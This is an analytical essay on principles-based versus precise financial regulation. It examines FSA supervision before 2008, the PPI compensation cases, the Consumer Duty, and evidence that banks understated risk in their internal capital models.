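An invented example shows why the same vague wording can make one company cautious and another complacent. Suppose full protection of customers' data costs a company $10 million a year and partial protection costs proportionately less. A precise rule requires 50 per cent protection, which costs $5 million, and a company that falls short pays $50 million if the regulator acts. The company complies if it thinks the regulator is more than 10 per cent likely to act.

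If a principle replaces the rule, the company believes the regulator could draw the line anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent, with every level equally likely. Its cheapest choice is either to provide 70 per cent, which is safe wherever the line falls, or to provide nothing and risk the fine. It chooses 70 per cent if the chance of enforcement is above 14 per cent.

| Chance that the regulator acts on a breach | Protection under the precise rule | Protection under the principle |
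|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 12% | 50% | None |
| 20% | 50% | 70% |

The company does more under the principle than under the rule if enforcement is strong. If enforcement is moderate, it does less, because the only safe level of protection is more expensive. Publicity has the same effect as a larger fine, which fits what the American privacy officers said about breach reports.

The example assumes that enforcement is equally likely under both laws. In practice, a regulator that hesitates to punish unforeseen breaches will probably act less often under the principle, even though the principle needs more enforcement to work. Enforcement also depends on capacity. Diamantis and Nithyanand note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* that only four of the 44 consumer protection initiatives in the FTC's 2023 budget request concerned data privacy, and one of those was an annual research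 conference.

### How this differs from regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the firms it oversees, can also make oversight lenient, but it can happen without a vague law. A captured agency could write precise licence conditions that only established companies can meet, and enforce them exactly as written.

Discretion can drift to firms even when officials want to be strict. Officials lose control because they lack information, accept common practice as the standard, or wait too long to object. Ford's 2011 article distinguishes the background influence of power from the incremental changes that happen inside any flexible process. Capture works mainly through power, while drift can happen through incremental changes alone.

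Leniency alone does not establish whether a regulator is unable to disagree with firms or chooses not to, or whether vague wording is to blame. Black notes that critics accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement although their rules were detailed. Australia's financial regulator became tougher after the insurer HIH collapsed, although the legislation had not changed. If an agency could disagree with firms but its leaders prefer to please the industry, new leaders may be enough. If it depends on firms for its data and its idea of good practice, new leaders would first have to rebuild its expertise.

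Regulatory capture and dependence on firms for information can also reinforce each other. An agency that hears mostly from firms may come to share their view of the public interest, and a captured agency has little reason to collect its own information.

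## What happened in British financial supervision before 2008?

In April 2007 the FSA published a paper committing to principles and "outcomes" over detailed rules wherever it could. Eighteen months later the government was buying shares in some of Britain's largest banks to keep them open. Many people concluded that principles had let the banks regulate themselves, but any of three other problems could have produced the same result: the FSA was thinly staffed, its scoring system steered attention away from banks, and ministers wanted it to do less.

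### How the FSA worked

The FSA supervised the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and also regulated how tens of thousands of firms treated their customers. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, lists the reasons the FSA gave for relying more on its Principles for Business. The FSA argued that detailed rules had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products, and that a long rulebook encouraged firms to follow the wording of rules without considering their purpose. It also argued that broad requirements would last longer in a changing market and that senior managers might read them.

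The FSA used a separate system to decide how closely to watch each firm. Supervisors multiplied the harm a firm's troubles could cause by the probability of trouble, and gave more attention to firms with high scores. Every two or three years a panel reviewed the firm. The FSA then wrote to the firm's board about the risks, normally attaching a list of actions called a risk mitigation programme. Between reviews, supervisors of the biggest firms held scheduled meetings with senior managers, which the FSA called "close and continuous" supervision. Black points out that the scoring did not use the Principles. A different part of the organisation had designed it, and the FSA used the Principles only when it was considering punishment.

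In 2006 the FSA added a "regulatory dividend". A firm that ran itself well and dealt openly with supervisors could expect benefits such as less frequent reviews or lower capital requirements. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) called this idea flawed and potentially dangerous because it rewarded firms for cooperation and controls that should have been the minimum.

Treating Customers Fairly, the initiative that spelled out what one of the Principles required, was far more demanding. The FSA set six outcomes and required firms to prove with internal data that they were achieving them. Firms had to send "mystery shoppers" to test their own sales staff. They did not have the final say on what counted as proof. When some firms offered surveys of satisfied customers as evidence that they had sold suitable products, the FSA refused to accept them, because a customer who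 cannot judge a complicated product may be happy with the wrong one.

Supervision of the banks' soundness was gentler, and politicians wanted it that way. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then the finance minister, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later Tony Blair, the prime minister, complained that heavy-handed FSA supervision was impeding business. The FSA's chairman wrote back to reassure him, mentioning that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the largest banks in the world. Black suggests that the retail side escaped this pressure because people who had bought bad pensions and investments were voters, and because no foreign financial centre was competing for their business, whereas London and New York were competing for the wholesale markets.

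The FSA's board paid little attention to whether banks were sound. Only one of the 61 major topics it discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned this. Board members later explained that they had shared the general belief that financial innovation had made the system more stable.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock had become Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender by borrowing short-term in the financial markets instead of relying on savers' deposits. In August 2007 that funding dried up. The Bank of England had to lend to it in September, depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and the government nationalised the bank in February 2008. The FSA had its internal auditors examine how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007, and published a summary in March 2008.

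The auditors counted eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock in 31 months. Moore (2008) adds in *The blame game* that none took place in 2005, five happened on a single day and two were phone calls. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 in the 2007 part of the period alone. Northern Rock was the only "high impact" firm without a risk mitigation programme. Until June 2006, a department that dealt mainly with insurance companies supervised the bank. The bank then passed to a team whose only other major firm was an insurer. In February 2007 it joined other deposit-taking banks, under its third head of department.

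A year earlier, the supervisors had proposed a formal review every two years, but FSA managers chose one every three years, according to Pollock's *FSA's many failings* (2008). The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) describes the three-year schedule as the lightest regime available. The auditors could not fully reconstruct the decision because staff had not kept formal records of the key meetings before it. FSA procedures did not require anyone to give the panel a developed financial analysis of the bank, which might have revealed how aggressively it planned to grow and how much it would borrow in the markets to fund that growth. For the later meetings, the auditors found five agendas and a typed record of part of one meeting. Meanwhile, the department that oversaw big banks had lost 20 posts in four years.

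Northern Rock came close to meeting the second of the three conditions for collapse. It judged its own compliance because nobody at the FSA was making a separate judgement. But the FSA never lost the power to overrule the bank, and few of the failings the auditors listed depended on how the FSA had worded its requirements. For example, a supervisor that holds no meetings with a bank for a year would miss breaches of precise rules as well as broad principles.

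The FSA's board drew the same conclusion. In its March 2008 press release on the audit, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, it reaffirmed its support for "more principles-based regulation" and promised to carry it out better. Executives from leading British banks disagreed when they met American diplomats two days later. US Embassy London's *UK Financial Services Authority Admits Failings Re Northern Rock* (2008) reports that they thought the system itself had failed, because its scoring never moved Northern Rock up the scale as the bank's mortgage lending grew.

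Nobody can be sure that better supervision would have saved Northern Rock. Hector Sants, who had become the FSA's chief executive in July 2007, called the effect on the outcome "impossible to judge" (quoted in Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). According to Pollock, the FSA had assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash in a crisis. Even diligent supervisors who held every meeting might not have worried if they shared that assumption.

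### RBS and HBOS

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) is a better test of the FSA's approach, because the FSA's supervisors there mostly did what their managers asked. They held 511 meetings with the bank between the start of 2005 and its failure in October 2008, when it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England. The government then put £45.5 billion into RBS to prevent its collapse. The FSA concluded that its approach was deficient and that its senior managers had made seriously mistaken decisions about staff and priorities.

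| Date | Staff on the RBS team | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 | Full review leads to a list of 42 issues for RBS to deal with |
| October 2006 | 7.5 | Desk-based review finds better controls |
| September 2007 | 5 | Full review cuts the list to 16 issues |
| October 2007 | 4.5 | RBS and two partners complete their purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO |
| October 2008 | 7 | RBS fails |
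| June 2011 | 23 | The FSA has rebuilt its supervision of large banks |

The staffing figures for 2007 and 2008 count half of a team that supervised both RBS and Barclays. At one point a single person covered the investment banking businesses of both banks.

In 2005 the supervisors saw that RBS was lending heavily on commercial property and considered capping its commercial lending. They decided that the bank's own board should set growth targets, and instead asked for better stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a severe downturn. Progress on the tests was slow, and the FSA did not return to the idea of a cap.

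That year the supervisors also followed common practice by showing RBS's chief executive a draft of their letter assessing the bank before they sent it to his board. He proposed changes, and they accepted two that the FSA's later reviewers thought they should have refused. One of these may have weakened the warning about how the bank managed the risks of its corporate lending.

The FSA awarded RBS a regulatory dividend in its letter of 25 October 2007, weeks after the run on Northern Rock and just after the ABN AMRO takeover. The letter did not assess the takeover, which became a major cause of RBS's failure. RBS had based its bid on "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from ABN AMRO, and the law did not require RBS to get the FSA's approval.

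The FSA investigated afterwards and punished nobody at RBS's top level. Its lawyers saw very little chance of winning a case over the bank's careless research into ABN AMRO, because no code or standard defined adequate research and what RBS had done was typical of contested takeovers. This is the strongest evidence in the episode that vague law mattered. Poor common practice had become the measure of reasonable conduct, as Edelman's theory would predict.

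The case of HBOS, another large bank that collapsed in 2008, weakens that evidence. In 2012 the FSA fined Peter Cummings, the former head of its corporate lending, £500,000 and banned him from the industry for failing to manage his division with due skill, care and diligence, a very broad legal duty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which replaced the FSA in 2013, reported on the bank in 2015 and found much the same supervisory faults as at RBS, including too few staff and too much trust in management. In a separate review of the enforcement decisions, the barrister Andrew Green criticised the FSA for investigating only Cummings. The FSA could therefore use a broad duty to bring a case against a senior banker when it was willing to, although errors of judgement in a takeover are harder to prove than years of reckless lending.

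### Did principles cause the failures?

Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, wrote in *The Turner Review* of March 2009 that the FSA had believed that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's managers understand its risks better than any regulator. It had therefore checked whether banks had the right committees, systems and reporting lines, and had rarely asked whether their business made sense. Turner also called "light touch" something of a caricature, because the FSA had never used the phrase and had always applied a clear set of rules.

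Sants put more of the blame on principles, telling an audience that month that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Black takes the remark seriously, because the crisis had destroyed the trust on which the approach depends. But it is an incomplete diagnosis, because a principles-based regulator can choose whether to rely on managers' good character. Treating Customers Fairly, for example, applied a principle without relying on firms' assurances.

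Black's main objection to blaming principles is that the crisis tested many kinds of regulation around the world, including detailed rules, and all of them failed at least once. Two of the worst failures in Britain involved numerical requirements. The test for banks' cash reserves covered only sterling, while RBS borrowed heavily in other currencies. The newest version of the elaborate international capital rules let big banks calculate their own requirements with internal models. By the stricter definition that regulators adopted afterwards, RBS had a core capital ratio of about 2 per cent at the end of 2007. The new standard for a bank like RBS was at least 9.5 per cent in normal times.

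Turner's comparison of national systems supports the same conclusion. At a bank the size of Citibank, one American agency alone kept more than 30 examiners on site to check individual loan files. Even after expanding, the FSA planned 10 to 20 supervisors for a major bank, none of them permanently on site. Yet the American system prevented failures no better than the British one. Canada supervised lightly, much as Britain did, and its banks came through well. Turner thought the more likely reasons were Canada's mortgage regulation and its cap on banks' total borrowing relative to their capital. He also credited Spain's requirement that banks set aside reserves in good years, though Spain needed European loans to rescue some of its banks in 2012. With so few countries to compare, this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the delegation model, in which a floor helps most where the firm's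 interests differ most from the public's.

Black found that the FSA's supervision changed completely after the crisis, while its rulebook kept the same character and its eleven Principles stayed in place. The FSA had previously checked little beyond the honesty of candidates for influential posts at financial firms, but between October 2008 and January 2010 it interviewed 332 of them and rejected 25. Supervisory staff grew by 30 per cent, and supervisors began to question business plans. The wording of the law hardly changed, so it cannot explain why the FSA watched the banks more closely.

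Before the crisis, the FSA was already using its Principles more aggressively in some areas. The share of its enforcement cases that rested on Principles alone rose from 30 per cent in 2006–07 to 44 per cent in 2007–08. Black concludes that the FSA was arguably "not principles based enough", because it never applied the methods of Treating Customers Fairly to the soundness of banks.

That excuses the policy a little too much. The FSA presented principles, the regulatory dividend and reliance on senior managers as a single package, and in the same period it moved to "fewer, better staff". In its report on RBS, the FSA observed that the small team could still do its job as the FSA then defined it, because the job had come to mean relying on the bank. Principles did not require the FSA to cut its teams, but they gave it a respectable reason to think small teams were enough.

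Ford, writing soon after the crisis, also defended principles-based regulation and blamed regulators who lacked the capacity to challenge the industry. Financial products had become too complex for them to follow, and Ford thought regulators were wrong to treat innovation as good in itself. They were also too close to the firms they oversaw, and a lack of diversity and independence among regulators and industry contributed to "groupthink".

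The FSA's records support the last point. In October 2006 its risk committee discussed the collapse of Amaranth, a large hedge fund, and concluded that markets had become more resilient. Ford wanted people from outside the industry's circle to help decide what principles mean. This would have helped only if the outsiders doubted the prevailing view, and in 2006 the International Monetary Fund was also describing the spread of credit risk as a source of stability. Ford's other suggestion, that some requirements such as bank capital might work better as fixed rules, looks more dependable because a fixed minimum applies even when nobody doubts the prevailing view.

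### Payment protection insurance

The same regulator, using the same Principles, also oversaw one of the most expensive enforcement efforts in consumer finance history, over payment protection insurance (PPI). PPI covered the repayments on a loan, mortgage or credit card if the borrower fell ill or lost their job. British lenders sold tens of millions of policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010. Many buyers were self-employed or already ill and could never have made a successful claim. Others thought they had to buy the insurance to get the loan, or did not know they had bought it.

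The FSA began regulating these sales in January 2005, with detailed rules on what sellers had to disclose and how they should give advice. That September, Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal and money problems, filed a formal complaint about the whole market. The FSA inspected firms and fined some. In 2008 it fined the furniture retailer Land of Leather £210,000 for letting untrained staff sell the insurance, and fined its chief executive £14,000, which Black records as the first such fine on the head of a listed company. The fines were tiny compared with the profits, and sales continued.

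In August 2010 the FSA changed its approach and told firms to judge past sales against the Principles as well as the detailed rules when customers complained. Firms also had to look for patterns in the complaints and consider contacting customers who had not complained. The banks' trade body, the British Bankers' Association, asked the High Court to strike the policy down.

In *British Bankers' Association v FSA*, the banks challenged a central part of principles-based oversight. The FSA had written specific rules for selling insurance, and firms had built their sales processes around them. The banks argued that if a general duty of fairness could demand more than those rules did, nobody could know in advance what the law required. They added that the FSA's handbook did not let customers sue over a breach of a Principle, so the regulator could not make firms pay compensation for one. They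 also argued that Parliament had created a separate procedure for industry-wide compensation and that the FSA was evading it.

In April 2011 Mr Justice Ouseley rejected all three arguments. He described the Principles as the "ever present substrata" beneath the specific rules. The rules apply the Principles to particular situations and cannot replace or contradict them, so a firm that has followed every rule may still have treated a customer unfairly. It did not matter that customers could not sue, because they could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, a free public service that settles disputes with financial firms. The Ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable" and can uphold claims that would fail in court. Lloyds, the bank with the most to lose, withdrew from the case within weeks and set aside £3.2 billion. The association then decided not to appeal.

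In a later case, a broad legal standard covered conduct that the detailed rules allowed. In 2006 Susan Plevin borrowed £34,000 from the lender Paragon and bought a payment protection insurance (PPI) policy for £5,780. Commission made up 71.8 per cent of that price. Nobody told her, and the detailed rules did not require anyone to. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the failure to tell her still made her relationship with the lender unfair under consumer credit law, which does not define "unfair". The FCA then wrote rules under which customers could claim for excessive hidden commission, and set August 2019 as the deadline for all PPI complaints.

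Between January 2011 and the end of 2019, firms paid £38.3 billion in compensation. That is not far short of what the government spent on its RBS shares, but this time the money came from firms and their shareholders. It is unclear how much of the compensation depended on the Principles, because many of the sales had also broken the detailed rules. But after the ruling, firms could no longer defend themselves by showing they had followed the rulebook, and the banks stopped resisting in court.

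The banks did not write the details of their duty in this case, and their own view of whether they had complied did not decide the outcome. One reason the outcome differed so much from that of RBS is that enforcement did not depend on a handful of supervisors. Millions of customers knew what had happened to them, complaining was free, and the ombudsman and the courts could each overrule the firm. Customers cannot police a bank's soundness in the same way, because depositors cannot tell that their bank holds too little capital, and by the time they suspect it, a run has already begun.

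Some customers also waited more than ten years for compensation, and a good part of the money went to claims companies that took a share of the payout for filing complaints customers could have filed for free. The banks' objection about certainty had some merit, since a firm could have read every PPI rule in 2005 without knowing that a court would later find its commission unfair. Compensation can work for an overpriced insurance policy because money repairs most of the damage, but it would have done much less for people who lost their jobs in the recession that followed the banking crisis.

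### The Consumer Duty

The FCA responded with a stronger principle and more work in advance. The Consumer Duty came into force in July 2023 for products on sale and a year later for older ones. It added a twelfth Principle, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Firms could read the old duty to treat customers fairly as requiring a fair process, but the new one makes them responsible for results, including whether the price is reasonable for what the customer gets.

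Three broad rules under the new Principle require firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More specific rules cover product design, price and value, clear communication and customer service, and the FCA issued more than 100 pages of guidance on them. Firms have to collect data on how their customers fare, and each board must review the results every year. Customers still cannot sue over a breach, but they can complain to the ombudsman.

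Much of this repeats Treating Customers Fairly with firmer legal backing. The FCA's early use of its powers over value suggests that it learned something from PPI. In 2024 it examined GAP car insurance, which covers the difference between what a buyer paid for a car, or still owes on it, and what an ordinary insurer will pay if it is written off. Insurers paid out only about 6 per cent of premiums in claims. Firms with most of the market agreed to stop selling GAP until they could show that it was fair value. This is one small product, but the FCA stopped most sales within months, without waiting for a court.

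Political pressure has since come to resemble that of 2005. A 2023 law gave the FCA a secondary objective of supporting Britain's growth and international competitiveness. In November 2024 the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, argued that post-crisis rules had gone too far in trying to eliminate risk. The FCA began asking firms which detailed requirements the Consumer Duty had made unnecessary, and in 2025 it withdrew old guidance and dropped its expectation that each board appoint a champion for the Duty. In its strategy for 2025 to 2030, the FCA promises less intensive supervision for firms that are demonstrably trying to do the right thing, which is close to the earlier regulatory dividend.

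The FCA has also declined to write special rules for financial firms' use of AI, and relies instead on the Consumer Duty and senior managers' personal accountability. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers to harm. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI.

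## What happened when banks' own models set their capital?

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in or left in, which the bank never has to repay. If a bank makes €100 of loans and borrows €92 of that from depositors and others, the remaining €8 is capital. The bank can then lose €8 on its loans before anyone who lent to it loses money.

Banks tend to want less capital than is good for everyone else. Governments insure deposits and often rescue large banks, so a bank's lenders have less reason to worry when its capital is low. Its owners keep the profits but may share losses with the public. Regulators therefore set a minimum, and from 2007 many of them let the largest banks calculate much of it themselves.

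### From fixed weights to the banks' own estimates

Under Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, reached in 1988, a bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight of between 0 and 100 per cent, added up the results and held capital equal to 8 per cent of the total. Any loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent, so a €10 million loan required €800,000 of capital whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or close to bankruptcy. Since riskier companies pay more interest, banks had a reason to prefer lending to them.

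Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to fix this. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could replace the fixed risk weight with one based on its own estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Regulators wrote the formula that turned the estimate into a capital requirement. In an advanced version, the bank also estimated how much the borrower would owe at default and how much of that it would lose.

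Take an unsecured €10 million loan under the simpler version, and suppose the bank puts the chance of default at 0.38 per cent. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The formula works out how many such borrowers would default in a year so bad that it comes once in a thousand. Here the result is about 8.3 per cent.
2. It assumes that the bank loses 45 per cent of what they owe, or 3.7 per cent of the money lent.
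3. It subtracts the 0.17 per cent that the bank should expect to lose in an average year.
4. It increases the remainder by 37 per cent because the loan is assumed to run for two and a half years, and then by another 6 per cent that regulators added to the whole system.

The answer is 5.19 per cent of the loan, or €519,000.

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Capital required for a €10 million loan |
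|---|---|
| None (fixed weight of 100%) | €800,000 |
| 0.54% | €609,000 |
| 0.38% | €519,000 |
| 0.06% | €190,000 |

A bank that reports a 0.38 per cent chance of default when the true figure is 0.54 per cent needs €90,000 less capital, enough to support another €1.7 million of similar lending. Nobody can prove the estimate wrong from one loan, because the borrower will probably repay either way.

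The formula is as precise as any rule, but the bank supplies the most important number, so Ford treats Basel II as essentially principles-based. On paper it resembled enforced self-regulation, because the state had to approve each bank's models before the bank could use them to set its capital. Checking them was difficult because many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of settings between them. Supervisors also approved only the model, and the bank used it to produce new estimates every year.

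### German banks and the loans that counted

Germany brought in Basel II gradually, which let economists compare risk estimates that affected a bank's capital with estimates that did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used central bank records of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 chose to use models, but those banks made about half the loans.

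Each of the 45 banks had to move its loan portfolios to the new method one at a time, after supervisors had examined the model for each. To win approval, a bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. So for some years, the same bank had some loans whose capital depended on its estimates and others that still had the fixed weight, and it reported estimates for both.

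Banks' estimates of default rates were about right or slightly too high when they had no effect on capital. Estimates that did affect capital averaged 1.8 per cent, while borrowers defaulted at between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent a year. Among banks lending to the same company in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower if they counted towards capital.

The interest rates that banks charged suggest they knew the loans under models were riskier than the models estimated. They charged an average of 8.8 per cent on those loans and 7.9 per cent on the rest. Behn and colleagues had to infer these rates from repayment records for a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison with defaults.

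Banks under-reported default risk most for very safe borrowers, where the capital formula is steepest and a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06 per cent, while the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same company than banks with more.

Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The figure is rough, and the five years include a deep recession, when estimates based on past data would be too low even at an honest bank. But the recession also hit the fixed-weight loans, and the difference between the two groups lasted into the recovery.

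The low estimates were concentrated in loans made after the reform, rather than coming from banks lowering the numbers on old loans when a portfolio moved to the new method. One likely explanation is that loan officers stopped recording unfavorable impressions of borrowers that didn't show up in the accounts. The approved models were slightly better than the unapproved ones at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest, so a supervisor could have been right to approve a model whose estimates then came out too low. Banks had to check their models against actual defaults every year, but the gap persisted to the end of the data.

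The banks that used models increased their lending by about 9 per cent relative to those that did not. Large banks thus gained business from smaller ones partly because they held less capital against the same kind of risk. The effect was much stronger under the advanced version, which let banks set more of the numbers themselves. The study does not settle whether the extra lending was worth the lower capital.

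### When banks disagreed about the same borrower

When several banks share a loan, known as a syndicated loan, each must estimate the same company's chance of default. American regulators collect those estimates. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared them for 15 very large banks and nearly 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013, measuring how far each bank was from the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter.

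One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the middle, and another's were 69 per cent above it. The low estimates tended to come from banks with less capital. Across whole loan portfolios, estimates from banks with little capital and banks with ample capital differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the capital required for a typical portfolio by a third.

The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital rose and fell, which suggests that it doesn't just reflect a more relaxed attitude to risk at banks with little capital. To test whether banks may simply take part only in loans they happen to view favourably, Plosser and Santos looked at new loans from the lead bank's side, since the lead bank arranges the deal and can hardly avoid keeping a share. The link with capital was even stronger for lead banks. It was weaker for companies listed on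 a stock exchange, where public information leaves less room for judgement.

The study cannot show which bank was right, because it compares the banks' estimates with each other and not with whether borrowers later defaulted. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet set their capital. The German results do include a comparison with defaults, and together the two studies make an innocent explanation for the differences hard to accept. They also suggest an easy check for a supervisor who cannot follow a bank's model, which is to ask why its estimate for a company is half of everyone else's.

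### Trading losses that were not supposed to happen

Banks also used their own models to measure the risk of the securities they traded. The usual measure, value at risk, is a loss the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators set capital at three times the value at risk over ten days. Unlike the chance of default on a loan, this estimate is easy to test, because regulators can compare it with the bank's actual losses. A bank whose losses exceeded the estimate five or more times in a year faced closer scrutiny and a higher multiple, which rose to four after ten breaches.

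Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted breaches in 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches a quarter.

| Period | Average breaches per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |

Breaches jumped during the crisis, although the average over the whole period was 0.54 per bank per quarter, which makes the models look fine. The jump might mean only that markets became more volatile than any model had allowed for, but breaches also depended on the bank. After a typical fall in its equity (one standard deviation), a bank had 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, more than twice the average number.

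The penalty offers another test, because a bank with four breaches in the past year has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the cost. Begley and colleagues found that banks just past this threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just short of it. Model quality could explain some of this, since banks with more breaches last year probably have worse models, but it is less clear why quality should change abruptly between four and five breaches.

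The penalty came too late to work well, because a bank short of capital could hold less today and risk having to hold more in a few months, when raising it might be easier. The link between low equity and breaches was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress. The delegation model's assumption of a constant bias fails most clearly here, because a weak bank has more reason than a strong one to understate its risks. Its supervisor also most needs an accurate figure when the bank is weak.

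### The investment banks that volunteered

Until 2004, no American regulator supervised the country's big independent investment banks as whole groups. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw their brokerage subsidiaries, but not the parent companies or many of their other businesses. The banks then faced restrictions under European law on their operations in Europe unless an American regulator began supervising the whole groups.

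The SEC set up the voluntary Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. An investment bank could apply for an exemption from the ordinary capital rule for brokers and use its own mathematical models instead. In return, its parent company let the SEC supervise the entire group. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns all joined.

About 25 people ran the programme. About 13 monitored the firms, with a team of three for each firm, and seven carried out inspections. The SEC approved four of the five firms before it had finished inspecting them.

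Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, when lenders refused to renew its short-term loans even against good collateral. JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve. That September, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) examined the agency's supervision of the firm. By its own figures, Bear Stearns had met every capital and cash requirement of the programme throughout, including its final week. It had to hold $5 billion in cash or easily sold assets, and in early March it had $21 billion.

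Its total assets were about 33 times its shareholders' equity, so a fall of about 3 per cent in their value would have wiped out that equity. The programme required capital of at least 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets, not total assets. If we ignore differences in what counts as capital, a firm with $3 of capital and $100 of assets would pass if the risk weights reduced those assets to $30 or less.

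The supervisors had noticed much of what later went wrong. They knew that Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its own internal limits allowed, and that its risk managers were short-staffed, at times lacked expertise in mortgages and sat close to the traders they were supposed to restrain. The SEC Office of Inspector General found no sign that the supervisors had tried to limit the mortgage holdings or, before March 2008, pressed the firm to raise more capital. They behaved as if they had no authority to demand more capital while the firm's capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent. The fixed number weakened supervision here because officials treated meeting it as sufficient, even though they had wider powers.

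Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme as the report came out. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the firms' freedom to leave had weakened the SEC's authority. The programme had little left to supervise by then, because Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had just moved to the Federal Reserve's supervision.

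Cox's explanation is plausible but convenient, because it blames the law. A right to leave might deter officials from making hard demands, but it does not explain why they approved firms before finishing their inspections. It also cannot explain similar failures elsewhere. British banks could not opt out of the FSA's supervision, yet the FSA did not press RBS much harder.

### Did the 2004 programme cause the borrowing?

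According to many accounts of the crisis, the SEC removed a 15-to-1 limit on investment banks' debt in 2004, and their borrowing then soared. A former head of the SEC division that ran the programme blamed the losses on inadequate capital and "the lack of constraints on the incurring of debt". In *After the fall*, Cioffi lists leverage ratios and capital requirements among the least regulated parts of American finance, where he thinks the crisis began. He attributes this to 25 years of policy that favoured self-regulation.

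This story overstates the reach of the old limit, which applied only to the brokerage subsidiary, while the 33 to 1 at Bear Stearns was for the whole group. A broker could also choose a different test, which required capital of at least 2 per cent of certain customer debts and set no ceiling on total borrowing. The big firms had generally used it for years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2009 that several of the groups had been more leveraged at the end of 1998 than at the end of 2006.

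The investment banks' leverage rose after 2004, but it had reached similar levels before without the programme. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that the SEC abolished a cap that had been holding them back. The stronger criticism is that the SEC gained the power to supervise whole groups, saw that Bear Stearns was heavily indebted and still set no limit. In its report, the SEC Office of Inspector General called it "entirely possible" that high leverage had helped to destroy lenders' confidence, but it did not try to establish what caused Bear Stearns's collapse. The SEC division in charge called the report flawed, though it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

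### Leverage caps and output floors

Since the 1980s, Canada's banking supervisor had used a simpler limit, capping a bank's total assets at a multiple of its capital. By the time of the crisis the multiple was normally 20, or up to 23 with special permission. The cap ignored risk weights, so a bank could not escape it by reporting lower estimates of risk. Canadian banks still used internal models, but the models could reduce their capital only until the banks reached the cap.

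Such a cap is not enough by itself. American commercial banks also had a minimum ratio of capital to assets, and Citigroup still needed a government rescue in November 2008. The American measure left out many of banks' off-balance-sheet commitments. As under Basel I, a bank at the cap can also earn more by replacing safe assets with risky ones. Risk weights discourage that, which is a good reason to have both.

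After the crisis, the Basel Committee kept banks' models but added minimum requirements, much as the delegation model implies it should. Basel III requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3 per cent of its total exposures, including many off-balance-sheet commitments, whatever their risk weights. In 2017 the committee added an output floor, under which the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its models may not fall below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give.

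If a bank made only loans like the €10 million one, and the standard requirement was still €800,000 for each, the floor would be €580,000 per loan. That is close to the €610,000 that actual defaults among the safest German loans implied. A bank that estimated a 0.06 per cent chance of default would have to hold €580,000 instead of €190,000. But a bank with an accurate estimate of 0.38 per cent would also have to hold €580,000, when its real risk called for €519,000. The floor applies equally to honest and biased estimates, and it reduces the reward for careful measurement at banks with safe borrowers.

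Banks have lobbied hard over this cost, and governments have moved at very different speeds.

| Place | Output floor in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Australia | 72.5%, in force since January 2023 |
| Canada | 67.5%; in February 2025 the supervisor postponed further increases until further notice |
| European Union | 55% under the 2024 law, rising to 72.5% in 2030, with relief for some loans until 2032 |
| United Kingdom | Not yet in force; due to start in January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 |
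| United States | No 72.5% floor, but the largest banks must also meet their requirements under a standard method |

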